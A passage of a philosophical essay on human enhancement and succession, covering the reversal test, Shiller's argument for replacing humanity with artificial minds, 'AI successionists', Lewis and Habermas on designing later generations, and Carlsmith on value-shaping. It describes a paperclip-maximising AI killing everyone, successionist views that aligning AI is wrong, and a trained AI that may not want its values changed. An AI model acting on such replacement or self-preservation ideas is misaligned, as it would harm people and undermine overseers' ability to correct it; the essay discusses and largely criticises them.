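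4. If the person has no good explanation, suspect status quo bias.

Someone who claims that the consequences would be worse if a trait were either raised or lowered by a given amount is claiming that its present level is at a peak. But most points on a curve with few peaks are on a slope, where a small step in one direction makes things better. So it would be surprising if the present level happened to be at a peak, unless something had put it there.

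Bostrom and Ord apply their reversal test to a safe and affordable way of raising everyone's intelligence. Critics say that cleverer people might get bored more easily or invent worse weapons. Few of these critics would want to make everyone slightly less intelligent, so they need to explain why the present level is best.

Opponents of altering a trait could say that evolution has already found its best level, which is plausible for the size of the heart relative to the body but less so for intelligence. Large brains made births dangerous for our ancestors and required food that was scarce, and our ancestors did not face modern tasks such as reading contracts. Evolution also favours traits that leave more descendants, which do not necessarily make life go well.

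Critics could instead object that altering human nature is risky because nobody can foresee the results. Bostrom and Ord reply that unforeseen results may be good as well as bad. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern people. The tribe could not have foreseen medicine, let alone poetry and jokes. The example is slightly biased in their favour, because we are the ones judging the outcome and we already value things like poetry. But they are right that uncertainty is a reason to avoid change only if the possible losses outweigh the possible gains.

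### What happens when the poison wears off

Critics may also object that the transition would be costly. The United States would probably be better off with the metric system, but changing every road sign and machine tool might cost more than the switch was worth. Cleverer children would likewise need new schoolbooks. Bostrom and Ord think such costs are small because people pay them once and keep the benefits permanently, but they offer a second test for anyone who disagrees.

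| Stage | If nobody acts, average intelligence will be | Proposed action | Usual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A poison that nobody can remove enters the water supply | 95 instead of 100 | Use a gene therapy that permanently adds 5 points | Yes |
| Years later, the poison is about to disappear | 105 instead of 100 | Damage people's brains to keep the average at 100 | No |

Someone who gives the usual answers ends up with a population at 105, the same level the therapy would have produced without the poison. People would have needed new schoolbooks in either case, so the disruption of the transition doesn't explain why the result should be welcome in one case but not the other.

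People may answer "no" at the second stage because poisoning people is horrible, without having any view about whether 105 is better than 100. Bostrom and Ord accept that acting and letting something happen may differ morally, and claim only that the consequences are the same. A gentler version of the case also supports their argument. If the therapy were a yearly pill, people could return to 100 just by not taking it, and I doubt many would want to.

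### Where the test fails

Bostrom and Ord don't expect the test to support every enhancement. If everyone became four inches taller, doors and cars would be the wrong size and nobody would gain much, so a person can reasonably reject the change. They also point out that Sandel seems to pass the test, because he objects to parents having more influence over their children's traits and apparently thinks they already have too much.

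The US President's Council on Bioethics did less well on this test. It worried that much longer lives might lose some of their worth, but said that it would not want lives to be shorter either. Bostrom and Ord complain that it never explained why. Someone who fails the test needs to give an argument for their view, though the view may still be true, since a biased person can be right by luck.

Sometimes there is an obvious reason to oppose changing a trait in either direction. Suppose someone opposes both a drug that shortens grief and one that lengthens it. She might explain that a widow who felt fine after a week would hardly seem to have loved her husband, while forty years of misery would ruin the rest of her life. This is a good reason to think that the best amount of grief is somewhere in between, but not that it is exactly the amount we evolved to feel.

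Cohen's idea of particular value provides a different kind of answer, because replacing an existing thing loses that value whichever direction the change takes. The idea does little to protect our present level of intelligence, since making people slightly cleverer doesn't replace them. It has more force against changes so large that humanity would no longer be the same thing. Bostrom and Ord concede in a footnote that their test is less conclusive about very large changes, because a wide range of levels is more likely to contain a peak. The test therefore works best for small improvements and worst for the change from human to posthuman, since exchanging our species for another kind of being is hardly a step along a scale.

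### Values that belong to a species

The philosopher Nicholas Agar, a critic of radical enhancement, replies to transhumanists that some values are rightly relative to a species. Something can be good for a posthuman without a human having reason to want it. A person who loves cooking for friends can admit that a creature without a stomach misses nothing by never eating dinner, but she would still lose something if she became one.

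Most of us would like to live in a more cooperative society. In his Oxford thesis, *Probing the risks of moral enhancement*, Fabiano (2018) argues that this interest would be completely fulfilled if we came to live in one, but only partly fulfilled if radically enhanced versions of us lived there instead, because the beings who enjoyed the result might not be our continuation. He treats this as a drawback to be weighed, since he still thinks deep moral enhancement would be extremely desirable if people took the right precautions.

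Agar's reply is strong against the claim that radical change must be good for the people who undergo it, but weaker against Bostrom, who already treats values as depending on what each person is like. They disagree about what humans would want if they knew what it was like to live a posthuman life. Agar also needs to explain why the species should be the boundary, since tastes and ideals also vary between cultures, and a person who grew up with one kind of music can come to love another. And if a posthuman life is good for a posthuman, someone might have a reason to create such beings even if no human has a reason to become one.

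### Whether the word "posthuman" is too vague

In *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*, Andrés Vaccari doubts that anyone can have a reason to become posthuman, because nobody knows what it would involve. In Vaccari's example, a person who has never tried kite-surfing can still have reasons to try it, since she knows that she likes flying and taking risks. To choose posthumanity for good reasons, she would need a similar link between her present values and her future life. Bostrom admits that our ability to imagine posthuman lives soon runs out, though he thinks we can make out the "nearer shores". Vaccari concludes that unknowns cannot be reasons, so posthumanity should carry no weight in debates about enhancement.

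Vaccari also questions why transhumanists treat new technology as urgent. Bostrom mentions that 150,000 people die each day without the chance to become posthuman. Vaccari answers that 40,000 children die each day of hunger and preventable disease, and that food and ordinary medicine could save them.

The word "posthuman" covers far too much. It might apply both to a gardener who lives to three hundred and to a single mind spread over a million bodies, and hardly any argument could hold for both. So it is sensible to ask about particular changes instead. This also counts against people who fear posthumans in general, since they don't know what they are rejecting.

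But people can have reasons to approach something they don't yet understand. Many emigrants knew little about the country they were going to, and relied on letters from those who had gone first. If some people chose a modest alteration and reported on it, others could learn from their reports and might then take a slightly larger step. Vaccari is right that nobody now has good reasons to choose the far end of such a series, but each step might still be reasonable for the people who take it.

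### Shiller's argument for replacement

Bostrom wants existing people to have the chance to become posthuman. He imagines someone painlessly killing all six billion people then alive and replacing them with six billion similar ones. He says we should strongly resist this because "Human beings are not disposable." He also thinks replacing the present population with posthumans would be worse than giving as many people as possible the opportunity to change.

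Derek Shiller thinks that replacement can be right if nobody is killed. The argument in Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, runs as follows:

1. We will be able to make artificial minds that are like ours in every morally relevant way we wish. They could be conscious, fall in love and write novels.
2. It will be fairly easy to leave out human failings such as cruelty, ageing and desires that nothing can satisfy.
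3. If we can make later generations' lives much better without giving up much ourselves, we should, even if this changes who will exist.
4. Land, energy and raw materials are limited, and they could support better lives for artificial creatures than for human beings.
5. Therefore, once we can make such creatures, we should bring our species to an end and use the resources for them.

Shiller rules out force and suicide as ways of replacing humanity. Each human generation could be smaller than the last, and the final one would live alongside its artificial descendants. He accepts that people may have a right to have human children, and says only that replacing ourselves would be the "good and decent" thing to do.

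The argument's moral force depends mostly on the third premise, which Shiller defends with the example of climate change. If we go on polluting, different people will meet and have different children, so those who suffer in two centuries would otherwise never have existed. As long as their lives are worth living, we haven't made any of them worse off. Most of us still think polluting would be wrong. Shiller infers that our duty is about how well future lives go, whoever lives them. And if we mustn't choose a much worse future for a small benefit, he sees no good reason why we may refuse a much better one to avoid a small sacrifice.

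One possible reason is that we owe future generations decent lives, but not the best lives anyone could design. Polluting can be wrong because it pushes people below a decent level. Having ordinary human children doesn't do that, at least where most children can expect to live well. Shiller says sceptics might hold the extreme view that we owe the future little. The view that we owe future generations only decent lives is much less extreme.

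Shiller answers several other objections. If a good life needs obstacles and imperfections, designers can include them, and evolution is very unlikely to have given us exactly the right amount of misery. He expects that perfecting human beings instead would be harder than starting afresh, and perfected humans would still need farmland. If we value variety, artificial creatures could differ from one another far more than people do. He would also accept a few small human communities for the sake of diversity.

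The premise about resources also seems to justify too many replacements. Once the successors exist, they may learn to design creatures who are happier still, or who need less energy. By Shiller's reasoning, they should then make way for those creatures, who should make way for any better ones that follow. Shiller might accept this. But someone who thinks that a flourishing civilisation may keep its place even when a better one is possible should ask why humanity may not keep its place too. Cohen's reason to keep what already has value would apply to both humanity and its successors, and Shiller doesn't discuss it.

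Shiller also has to show that we would lose little. Scheffler's work suggests that we might lose a great deal, since many human projects lose their point if nobody comes after us. Shiller could borrow an answer from Danaher, who argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that artificial offspring with some human-like qualities could carry on after we die, and so make our lives more meaningful. This would help the scientist whose work they finished, but parents who want grandchildren would benefit only if they could come to love the machines as family.

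### Page, Musk and the successionists

Arguments like Shiller's now have admirers in the technology industry. Page made his "specieist" remark at Musk's birthday party in 2015, as Alexander recounts. In 2026, Musk testified about their disagreement in his lawsuit against OpenAI, which he had helped to found. He said he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page said it would be fine as long as artificial intelligence survived, according to The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission*. This is only Musk's account. Gold, Delouya and Maruf (2026) reported in *Takeaways from day 1 of the Elon Musk and Sam Altman trial* that CNN had asked Google for comment.

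Musk no longer clearly opposes this view. In 2014 he hoped that humans were not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence, meaning the small program that starts up a computer and then has nothing more to do. According to Torres's *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026), he wrote in October 2026 that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Many readers took him to be endorsing the replacement of humans. But Gândul's *Elon Musk, teorii uluitoare despre extratereștri, roboți și Dumnezeu* (2026) quotes him in December as wanting a future in which both humanity and AI develop. The October and December statements are compatible, because in October he didn't say what should happen to people once the machines have left.

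The market researcher Dan Faggella has done the most to turn the idea into a cause. He wants people to work out what would make an artificial intelligence a "worthy successor". In *Richard Ngo*, an episode of his podcast, he defines worthy successors as posthuman intelligences that deserve to steer the future beyond humanity. The journalist Sigal Samuel attended his symposium on the subject in New York in September 2025 and described it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Faggella told the audience that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and that humanity carries it now as a torch carries a flame. If AI could carry it much further, and have kinds of bliss and moral value that we cannot imagine, he asked, shouldn't we let it?

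Samuel calls people with this view "AI successionists". She reports that some of them think it would be wrong even to align AI with human values, because the machines might become our moral superiors. One researcher from a large AI company told her that he didn't mind if humans failed to survive, since the machines had learned from human writing and our spirit would live on in them. This is survival only in a weak sense, because a library that outlasted its readers would also preserve their writing, and we wouldn't say the readers had survived.

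Samuel says the view is not fringe, and that staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI were there. But attendance is weak evidence of agreement. One speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, came to say that AI should remain a tool.

Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the label leaves out people who want transformed humans, rather than separate machines, to take over from our species. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has hoped for a merger. The Nation's *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun* quotes a 2017 post in which he wrote that humans could either be the bootloader for digital intelligence and then fade away, or work out how to merge with it. Torres is right that both paths could end with no unaltered humans, but they still differ morally. In a merger, at least some existing people would live to enjoy the result, as Bostrom wanted, while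 in Faggella's picture the benefits might all go to somebody else.

### Valuable to whom

Samuel's main reply to the successionists is that value is always value to someone. She argues that no one assigns value from a cosmic vantage point, and that we are valuable to ourselves. Williams said much the same about the importance of human beings.

This is a good answer to some of the successionists' rhetoric. When the AI researcher told Samuel that he was content with human extinction "on the cosmic level", he assumed a cosmic point of view that doesn't exist. But it doesn't defeat Shiller, who appeals to what people already think they owe to the future. A woman can send money to strangers abroad because she cares about them, without believing that the universe does, and she might care about happy machines in the same way. The machines' lives would also be valuable to the machines themselves.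 Samuel's principle explains why we may give weight to our own survival, but not how much weight to give it against the interests of others.

She doesn't want humanity to stay exactly as it is. She thinks humanists who defend a fixed set of human traits have no good guide to the future, since people have always altered themselves. Farming, for instance, changed their diet and so the shape of their jaws. She wants a new humanism that helps people judge which changes to welcome. She thinks the successionists have asked a fair question, but that most people would find their answer repugnant.

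### Alexander's two futures

In *Should The Future Be Human?*, Alexander says he can imagine some futures in which he would side with Page and others in which he would side with Musk. He had assumed that their values were irreconcilable.

In his optimistic future, AIs are like cleverer humans, with recognisable hopes and dreams. They live peacefully with people for a while, and some people merge with them. Eventually the machines and cyborgs settle the galaxy, while ordinary humans either stay on Earth or die out, perhaps because they prefer robots to real relationships. The members of the new civilisation argue about politics, make art we might not understand, and remember us fondly.

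In his pessimistic future, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. The AI isn't conscious. It has no interest in art or philosophy, and it does science only to make paperclips more efficiently. It destroys all records of human history to use the atoms in them.

Machines take over from humanity in both futures, so it isn't enough to say that AI should or shouldn't replace us. The two futures also differ in several ways, so it helps to change one thing at a time. Suppose the optimistic future looks the same from outside, but none of the machines has any experiences. Then nobody enjoys the art or minds losing the elections. Alexander thinks the end of consciousness might be a total loss. Shiller and Faggella should agree, because both want successors who have good experiences.

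It may be very hard to tell whether our successors would be conscious. Alexander hopes that anything clever enough to outcompete us would have to be conscious, but he considers it possible that only a small part of useful information processing is. Shiller calls it "a very reasonable stance" to doubt that we could ever know. This uncertainty matters more for replacement than for coexistence. People who wrongly believe that the machines living beside them are conscious may waste a lot of kindness on them, but if they make the same mistake about machines that replace them, there may be nobody left to have a good life.

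Conscious machines might still form a single mind. Alexander would prefer successors to be distinct individuals. He notes that millions of copies of a model can run at once, but he isn't sure whether they would form something like a nation or a hive. A single mind might be very happy, but it could not have friendships or disagree with anyone, so a person who values those things would think much was missing.

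Art and curiosity might disappear less noticeably. Alexander points out that any AI with a goal will have reason to study physics, but human music may be an accident of how our brains developed. Strong pressure to pursue a single goal could remove such things from a machine. He doesn't expect merging with AI to preserve them either, because he thinks the human part of a cyborg will eventually contribute nothing, as happened in chess. For about ten years after a computer beat the world champion, a grandmaster and a computer together could beat a computer alone, but now the grandmaster no longer helps.

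Finally, suppose that the machines in the optimistic future are conscious, varied and artistic, but that they replaced humanity by killing everyone. That would violate the same basic rights that Alexander thinks entitle us to resist the alien fleet. Shiller and Bostrom also reject forced replacement, and it remains wrong however good the killers' later lives are. This objection applies only to how the change happens, so it doesn't count against humanity dwindling by choice.

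Some people would welcome a new kind of being without wanting it to replace us. *Alignment and Succession, the Ideology of Successionism*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes an engineered forest with climbable trees, glowing mushrooms, bears that never attack people and no mosquitoes. Its writer would love to have such a forest but would not want it to replace all the others. Shiller would answer that resources are limited and that the better forest should have the land. That is a serious reply if everyone has to live on Earth, but in Alexander's optimistic future the machines have the rest of the galaxy and would lose very little by leaving one planet to human beings.

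## Whether shaping the values of later generations wrongs them

Whoever designs successors, as Shiller proposes, also decides what they will care about. Even if their lives go well, the successors may have a complaint against their designers for making that decision. C. S. Lewis (1944) gave the best-known version of this complaint in *The Abolition of Man*, where he argued that a generation able to shape the minds of all later ones would enslave them and lose its own freedom as well.

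### How power over nature becomes power over people

Lewis's first examples are the aeroplane, the radio and the contraceptive. A passenger who buys a ticket has not gained the power to fly, since the airline can refuse to sell him one, and other people can use aeroplanes to bomb him. Contraception lets people now alive decide who will exist later. If they use it for selective breeding, they also decide what later people will be like. The argument that follows runs roughly like this:

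1. Every new power over nature is a power that some people hold over others, including people not yet born.
2. Breeding, conditioning before birth and scientific propaganda will one day give some generation full control over human nature.
3. Everybody who lives afterwards will be what that generation's planners, the "Conditioners", chose to make them.
4. The Conditioners will see moral beliefs as things they manufacture, so no moral belief can tell them which ones to manufacture.
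5. They will therefore act on whatever impulses they happen to have.
6. So a few people will rule the whole human race, and impulse will rule those few.

Lewis thinks the common assumption that each generation will be more powerful than the one before overlooks the power earlier generations have over later ones. Suppose the thirtieth century gains control. Later people will have wonderful machines, but the Conditioners will already have settled how they use them. The last people will have the least power, because they will be the most subject to dead planners and will have hardly any successors to influence.

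The first step is too strong. In his 2024 essay *On the abolition of man*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that selling someone a flight is very different from bombing him, and that one person can gain power without anyone else losing it. He accepts the weaker claim that new tools often give people new ways to dominate each other. This weaker claim is enough for the rest of the argument, which is about one particular tool.

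### Young birds and poultry

Parents and teachers have always tried to shape the young, and Lewis does not object to this. He thinks the Conditioners would differ from them in two ways, the first being that the Conditioners would succeed. John Locke, for example, wanted children to have leaky shoes and no talent for poetry, and Lewis is grateful that real mothers, nurses and children obstinately thwarted such plans.

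The other difference, which Lewis thinks more important, is that earlier teachers were bound by the same standard as their pupils. He calls this standard the Tao, a Chinese word for "the Way". It is the belief that some attitudes really fit the world and others don't, so that a person who feels nothing at a great waterfall is missing something. He finds versions of it in Plato, Aristotle, Confucius, and Hindu, Jewish and Christian writings.

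His example is a Roman father who tells his son that it is sweet and fitting to die for one's country. The father believes this and is giving the boy the best he has. A modern teacher might think the sentiment is only a feeling but teach it anyway because the country needs soldiers. The father resembles a grown bird teaching a young one to fly, while the teacher resembles a poultry-keeper, who makes birds "thus or thus for purposes of which the birds know nothing".

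The father can be sincere and still be wrong. He may be sending his son to die in an unjust war, and the son loses his life whether he dies for a false belief or a useful one. But because father and son share a standard, the son can accuse his father of failing to meet it if the father later hides from the recruiting officer. Nobody could accuse the teacher of that, because he never applied the rule to himself.

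Initiation also leaves room for moral change. Lewis contrasts a theorist who wants to overhaul English spelling for the convenience of business with a great poet who changes the language because he knows and loves it. He thinks a moral reformer should work like the poet, by showing that one traditional rule conflicts with another that its defenders consider more basic. For example, a reformer could argue against slavery by appealing to the slaveholders' own belief that all men are brothers. So handing on the Tao would not lock in every current opinion, though Lewis thinks nobody could invent a wholly new value, any more than a new primary colour.

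### Judges who could rewrite the law

Lewis argues that even if the Conditioners felt a duty to do good, that duty couldn't guide them. He does not assume that they are wicked. They know how to produce a dozen different ideas of good, including their own, and have to decide which to produce. Duty can't settle the matter because it is one of the things they are deciding about. Nor can they appeal to the survival of the species, since they could also remove people's concern for that. The only motive left is "I want", which was never supposed to be more than a want. He thinks the Conditioners' wants will come from things like heredity, digestion and the weather, so that in the end nature will have conquered humanity.

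Carlsmith replies that the Conditioners can judge by the values they already have. Asked whether to make people love cruelty instead of joy, they can answer that they love joy and don't want a cruel world. Lewis would object that they are then using their love of joy to justify that same love. But someone can be able to change a value and still hold it. A father who had a pill that would end his love for his daughter would still love her, and that love would be an excellent reason not to take it.

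This defeats the fourth step as Lewis states it. A weaker version survives, because people who get used to treating values as raw material may become careless with them. Carlsmith shares that fear, noting that a tree stays beautiful when a logger stops noticing its beauty, but not when the logger cuts it up.

### A design that nobody can answer

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas reaches a conclusion close to Lewis's without relying on the Tao, or on any natural order that people must not disturb. Habermas (2003), in *The Future of Human Nature*, criticises "liberal eugenics", the practice of letting parents choose their children's genes as they see fit. He fears two effects on the children:

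- A designed person might no longer see herself as the sole author of her life, because someone else's intentions would be built into her from the start.
- She might no longer see herself as the equal of the people who designed her.

Parents who raise a child in the ordinary way also have intentions. Suppose a girl's parents push her to play the piano. She can argue with them, and at twenty she can work out why they did it and put it behind her. If they had instead selected genes for musical talent, there would have been no conversation for her to join. Habermas calls the genetic programme a mute fact that she cannot answer. If she rejects the plan behind it, he thinks she can only be fatalistic or resentful.

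A designed child is unequal to her designer because she can never change places with her designer. Ordinary children can't conceive their parents either, but they owe their parents only their existence, not a chosen set of traits. Habermas makes an exception for preventing terrible diseases, since a doctor can reasonably assume the future patient would consent.

The philosopher Thomas Nagel, among others, asked Habermas why it should matter whether a person's genes come from chance or from somebody's decision, since she has no control over either. Habermas answers that she can demand reasons for a decision. A young woman who wants to be an athlete can ask why her parents chose mathematical ability for her instead. They can't defend themselves by saying they wanted the best for her, because they could not have known what that would be, and even a very good memory can be a burden to someone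 who needs to forget.

Critics also point to parents who drill a small child until she becomes a tennis champion. Habermas agrees that such training, if irreversible, is open to the same objection. This is consistent, but it means the objection applies to any lasting decision about someone's character that she had no chance to refuse, whether or not it involves genes. He also concedes that the objection would disappear if the designed person could painlessly undo the change. Fenton (2006), in *Liberal eugenics and human nature*, challenges the distinction on different grounds, arguing that because of medicine we can no longer take for granted a clear line between the natural and the manufactured.

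We can't be sure how designed people would feel. Habermas himself wonders whether they might get used to the idea and say "so what?" A son whose parents had him so that someone would inherit the farm may well feel more designed than a girl whose parents chose genes for good eyesight.

The argument has a bigger gap. The person Habermas worries about is at odds with her parents' plan. A designer who could choose her values as well as her talents would make sure she agreed with the plan, so more complete control would produce no complaint. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin put a related case to Habermas, in which the design fixes a person's whole identity. Habermas admits that this person could not object, because she has no self apart from the design. He says that other people still could, but it is surprisingly hard to say what they should object to.

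### People who would not otherwise exist

Derek Parfit made this difficulty famous. *The Non-Identity Problem* (Parfit 1984) starts from the fact that each of us might never have existed. If your parents had conceived a few months later, a different egg and sperm would have met, and somebody else would have been born. Shiller's climate example relies on the same fact, since large policies eventually change who is alive.

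The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes a case of Parfit's in which a community uses up its resources instead of conserving them. People live slightly better for two centuries and much worse after that, but those who live in the worse period would not have existed without the policy. Many people are inclined to think that an act can be wrong only if it is worse for somebody, yet they also think this policy is wrong. The non-identity problem is the conflict between these two views.

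Carlsmith uses the same type of case against Lewis. A boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Alice, who cares only about making as many paperclips as possible. You divert it so that it instead hits a button that creates Bob, who loves joy, beauty and kindness, and who loves life so much that he would want anyone with the chance to create him to do so.

When you divert the boulder, you decide what kind of values will exist, but you don't enslave Bob or override anyone's wishes, because Alice never exists and Bob is glad that he does. Breaking into Alice's house while she slept and altering her brain so that she would love joy, by contrast, would override what she wants. Carlsmith thinks Lewis conflates these two acts, and that influence over distant generations is nearly always like diverting the boulder.

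The distinction is important, but it can't show that creating people with chosen values is harmless. Parfit's case is puzzling because a choice can seem wrong even though it is worse for nobody. Carlsmith accepts this, and imagines a dictator who fills the future with happy copies of himself, all loyal to his regime. The dictator hasn't brainwashed anyone, and every copy is glad to be alive, but this is surely a kind of tyranny over the future.

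The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists, as one proposed solution to the non-identity problem, the view that an act can be wrong because of the agent's reasons, attitudes or intentions. This view would support Lewis's argument. The dictator makes people in order to have subjects, as the poultry-keeper raises birds to be eaten. But someone who creates Bob partly because his life will be good for him is not treating him merely as a tool, even if she also likes what he will do.

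### Whether Bob is free

Lewis could say that Bob is a slave anyway, because somebody else decided what he would want. Carlsmith adds a machine to the story. It can make either paperclips or joy, and it will go to whichever person he creates. He creates Bob because he predicts that Bob will use it to make joy. Bob can think for as long as he likes, and he chooses joy because he loves it. Nobody has locked him up, held a gun to his head or put a device in his brain that shocks him whenever he thinks of paperclips.

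Carlsmith then asks readers to imagine learning that a powerful being had created them because they would come to pursue their current goals. They could still leave their jobs or join the circus. Their brains, bodies and surroundings would be the same, so if freedom depends on those things, the discovery can't have reduced it. A creator can exercise freedom without leaving his creatures with less.

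This is a form of compatibilism, the view that an action can be free even if its causes fully explain it. Someone who rejects compatibilism may say that Bob isn't free. But on that view, people whose values come from evolution and chance aren't free either, so the Conditioners would not have made anyone less free.

The reply seems right about Bob's choice between paperclips and joy. Habermas could accept all of it, because he claims that knowing about the design may change how a designed person sees herself, not that she lacks free will. Two people with identical brains will stop being identical when one of them learns that she was designed.

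Acting on one's values is also different from being able to reconsider them. A second Bob could have a maker who has arranged that he will never find an argument against joy interesting. He is as free as the first Bob to press either button, but he could not discover that he had been wrong about what is worth loving. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggested that Bob would be freer if he could understand why he had been given his values and then reject them. Whether he could do this seems a better test of his maker's respect for him than whether he acts freely today, and the dictator's copies would presumably fail it.

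The same dispute has arisen over robots. The philosopher Steve Petersen thinks it could be acceptable to create robot persons who want to serve us, partly because he sees no important difference between wants that come from a designer and those that come from birth and upbringing. According to Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Ethics of Designing People* (2019), Musial disputes this. Even if the origin of wants makes no important difference, a robot that could never stop wanting to serve would be worse off in one way than a butler who might someday resign.

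### Minds that already exist

Carlsmith's first reply applies to fewer cases than it may seem to, because people often shape each other's values in ways that are unlike diverting the boulder.

| Influence | Would the same person exist without it? | Does it override values she already has? | Can she refuse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating Bob instead of Alice | No | No | No |
| Editing one trait in an embryo | Yes | No | No |
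| Teaching a toddler to share | Yes | Hard to say | Only a little |
| Arguing with an adult | Yes | Not without her agreement | Yes |
| Altering an adult's brain in her sleep | Yes | Yes | No |

The non-identity problem arises only in the top row. Habermas's main case is in the second row, since he assumes that the same girl would have grown up with or without the edit. If the edit made things worse for her, she can therefore say that it did. The Superhappies' plan for the adults of *Three Worlds Collide* belongs in the bottom row.

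A natural rule is to influence people only in ways that they would endorse from their own point of view. This rule is hardest to apply to toddlers. Carlsmith imagines a parent who wants to teach a child compassion, but wonders whether the child is a follower of Ayn Rand at heart and would despise compassion after thinking it over. There may be no answer, because a small child's values aren't yet definite. The child is already partly a person, but the parents still have to shape some of its values.

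Asking what a child would want if she suddenly became very intelligent doesn't help, because a baby cares about milk, toys and her mother, and a vast intelligence devoted to those things would be monstrous. But Carlsmith sees a danger in dismissing someone's present values as too childish to count. Creatures who loved paperclips might dismiss his values for the same reason, and offer him what they consider a proper upbringing.

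Friends, lovers, novels and religions also change what adults care about most, and often nobody could have said beforehand whether the person would endorse the change. If all such influence were tyranny, anyone who hated tyranny would have to give up friendship. Carlsmith takes this as evidence that Lewis's idea of tyranny is too broad.

He also applies the point to AI researchers on his own side, who want machines to have human values and sometimes say that they are only creating Bob. But current methods train an AI by adjusting the same network repeatedly, and at some stage it may contain a mind that has its own values and does not want to lose them. If that mind matters morally, further training could be closer to rewriting Alice.

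### If there is a true morality, and if there is not

Lewis is a moral realist, meaning he thinks some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. Anti-realists deny this. In a lecture on his essays, Carlsmith (2024) describes the kind of anti-realism he has in mind, on which intelligent beings need not come to share the same values however clever they become. Careful reflection might give Alice a better idea of what counts as a paperclip, but it would not make her start to care about people.

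If realism is true, the Conditioners could make a terrible mistake by producing people who can't see what is really good. Even if they happened to give people the right values, they would be imposing their own will rather than passing on something that binds them too. Carlsmith takes both worries seriously, and is less sure than many of his readers that realism is false.

But realism can also make designers bolder. Dworkin was a realist, and according to Habermas he saw little point in the objection to parents choosing their children's genes. On Habermas's account, Dworkin thought that choosing traits for a child's own good was a matter of correct moral knowledge. If there are moral truths, some people will be confident that they have found them. Being right would not entitle anyone to use force either. Carlsmith remarks that Christians need not endorse inquisitions, and pictures the old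 birds shouting that the young ones will fly whether they like it or not. Lewis could answer that the Tao includes justice and good faith, which forbid such methods. In that case the limit comes from those particular rules, which an anti-realist can also adopt.

If anti-realism is true, Lewis's argument implies that even the Roman father is a poultry-keeper, since there is no Tao for him to pass on. Lewis says that a "dogmatic belief in objective value" is necessary for any rule that is not tyranny. Carlsmith objects that this shows only that things would be bad if objective values didn't exist, which is no reason to think they do. If the belief is false, holding it will not free anyone from a tyrant, and it may make the tyranny harder to notice because the tyrant will feel entitled to rule.

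Anti-realists have a problem here, as Carlsmith admits. Two realists who disagree about ethics can see themselves as looking for the same truth. An anti-realist can help Alice work out what follows from her love of paperclips, but if he wants her to love happiness instead, he seems only to be causing a change in her brain that suits him. It isn't obvious, then, how giving her a moral argument differs from injecting her with a drug that changes her values.

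He answers that the method still matters. He would be happy for other beings to present him with thought experiments in favour of paperclips, but not for them to adjust his neurons until he agreed. This seems right, and Habermas helps to explain why. Alice can examine an argument and reject it, but an injection gives her nothing to examine and may remove her wish to refuse before she has the chance.

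### Influence without tyranny

Carlsmith doesn't claim to have a complete theory for people who already exist, but he thinks it matters how an influence works and whether they consent to it, understand what they are getting into, and are free to stay away. Joining a monastery might change a man's values more than any advertisement does, but he knows that it will, and he can leave.

Changing someone's values by force may occasionally be right. Carlsmith imagines that you see, from a distance, a Nazi who is about to kill five children. You have no bullets, only a dart carrying a drug that will permanently make him kind and disloyal to Hitler. He would never agree to this, even after careful thought. Most people think you may kill him to save the children, so it would be strange if it were wrong to use the dart, and Carlsmith thinks you should prefer it to a bullet. But the dart is justified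 because he is about to commit murder. If he were a harmless man who stacked boxes of paperclips in his garden, the difference between his values and yours would not justify using it.

This gives a limited right of defence, not a general licence to improve people. It becomes hard to apply when the danger is less certain. A government might call every citizen with a bad temper a possible murderer. The case assumes an attack is under way and that nothing gentler would stop it. Hardly any programme for altering a whole population could meet those conditions.

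Creating new people with chosen values raises other questions. Carlsmith lists several ways in which it could go wrong:

- The new people might be unhappy that they exist, or that they have the values they do.
- Their creators might fail to give them the resources, rights or welfare that they owe them.
- People who already exist, or who come later, might have good reason to object.
- The creators might be wrong about the consequences, or might themselves reject the chosen values after more thought.

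The first item is a useful check, but designers can easily cheat it by making people who are pleased with everything. The last is harder to cheat because it depends on what the designers would think rather than what their creations have been built to say. Carlsmith concludes that humanity should become far wiser before it makes any irreversible choice of this kind. He also wants the process to be fair, inclusive and politically legitimate.

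### Who may choose

These conditions are mostly about how to influence later people, and they offer little guidance on who has the right to do it. Lewis feared a few hundred planners, but Carlsmith points out that even if everyone on Earth voted fairly, they would be few compared with all the people their decision might affect. Later people can't vote, and in Bob's case nobody knows whom to ask until the decision has been made.

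Habermas thinks a democratic law could not make genetic design legitimate. A law requiring parents to pursue some shared ideal would invade their private freedom, and a law letting parents choose would still leave the child without a say. He makes an exception only for preventing evils so serious that almost everyone would want to avoid them.

Carlsmith argues that somebody or something will shape the future's values even if we decline to choose them. If careful people hold back, less careful people may not, and they have no better claim to decide. If everybody holds back, the result will depend on things like natural selection and accident, which have produced kindness but also smallpox and wasps that eat caterpillars alive. Carlsmith adds that human beings are part of nature too, so a deliberate choice isn't less natural than an accident. The economist Robin Hanson, however, is more worried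 about attempts at control than about unguided change.

He does allow that accident has one advantage, because it doesn't dominate anyone. This is the advantage Habermas cares about most. A woman who inherits a bad temper by chance is no better off than one whose parents selected it, but she doesn't have to live knowing that someone else decided what she would be like. How much this advantage matters depends on what chance would produce. It seems a good reason to leave a child's sense of humour alone, but not to leave her with a strong urge to hurt people.

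The reader of Carlsmith's essay who wanted Bob to be able to reject his values also proposed a compromise that would let each generation make its own decisions and undo those of the past. This would address much of Lewis's fear, since no century could become the master of all the others. The reader saw that the compromise requires one exception, which is that no generation could be allowed to abolish its children's right to undo past decisions.

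## By whose values a change should be judged

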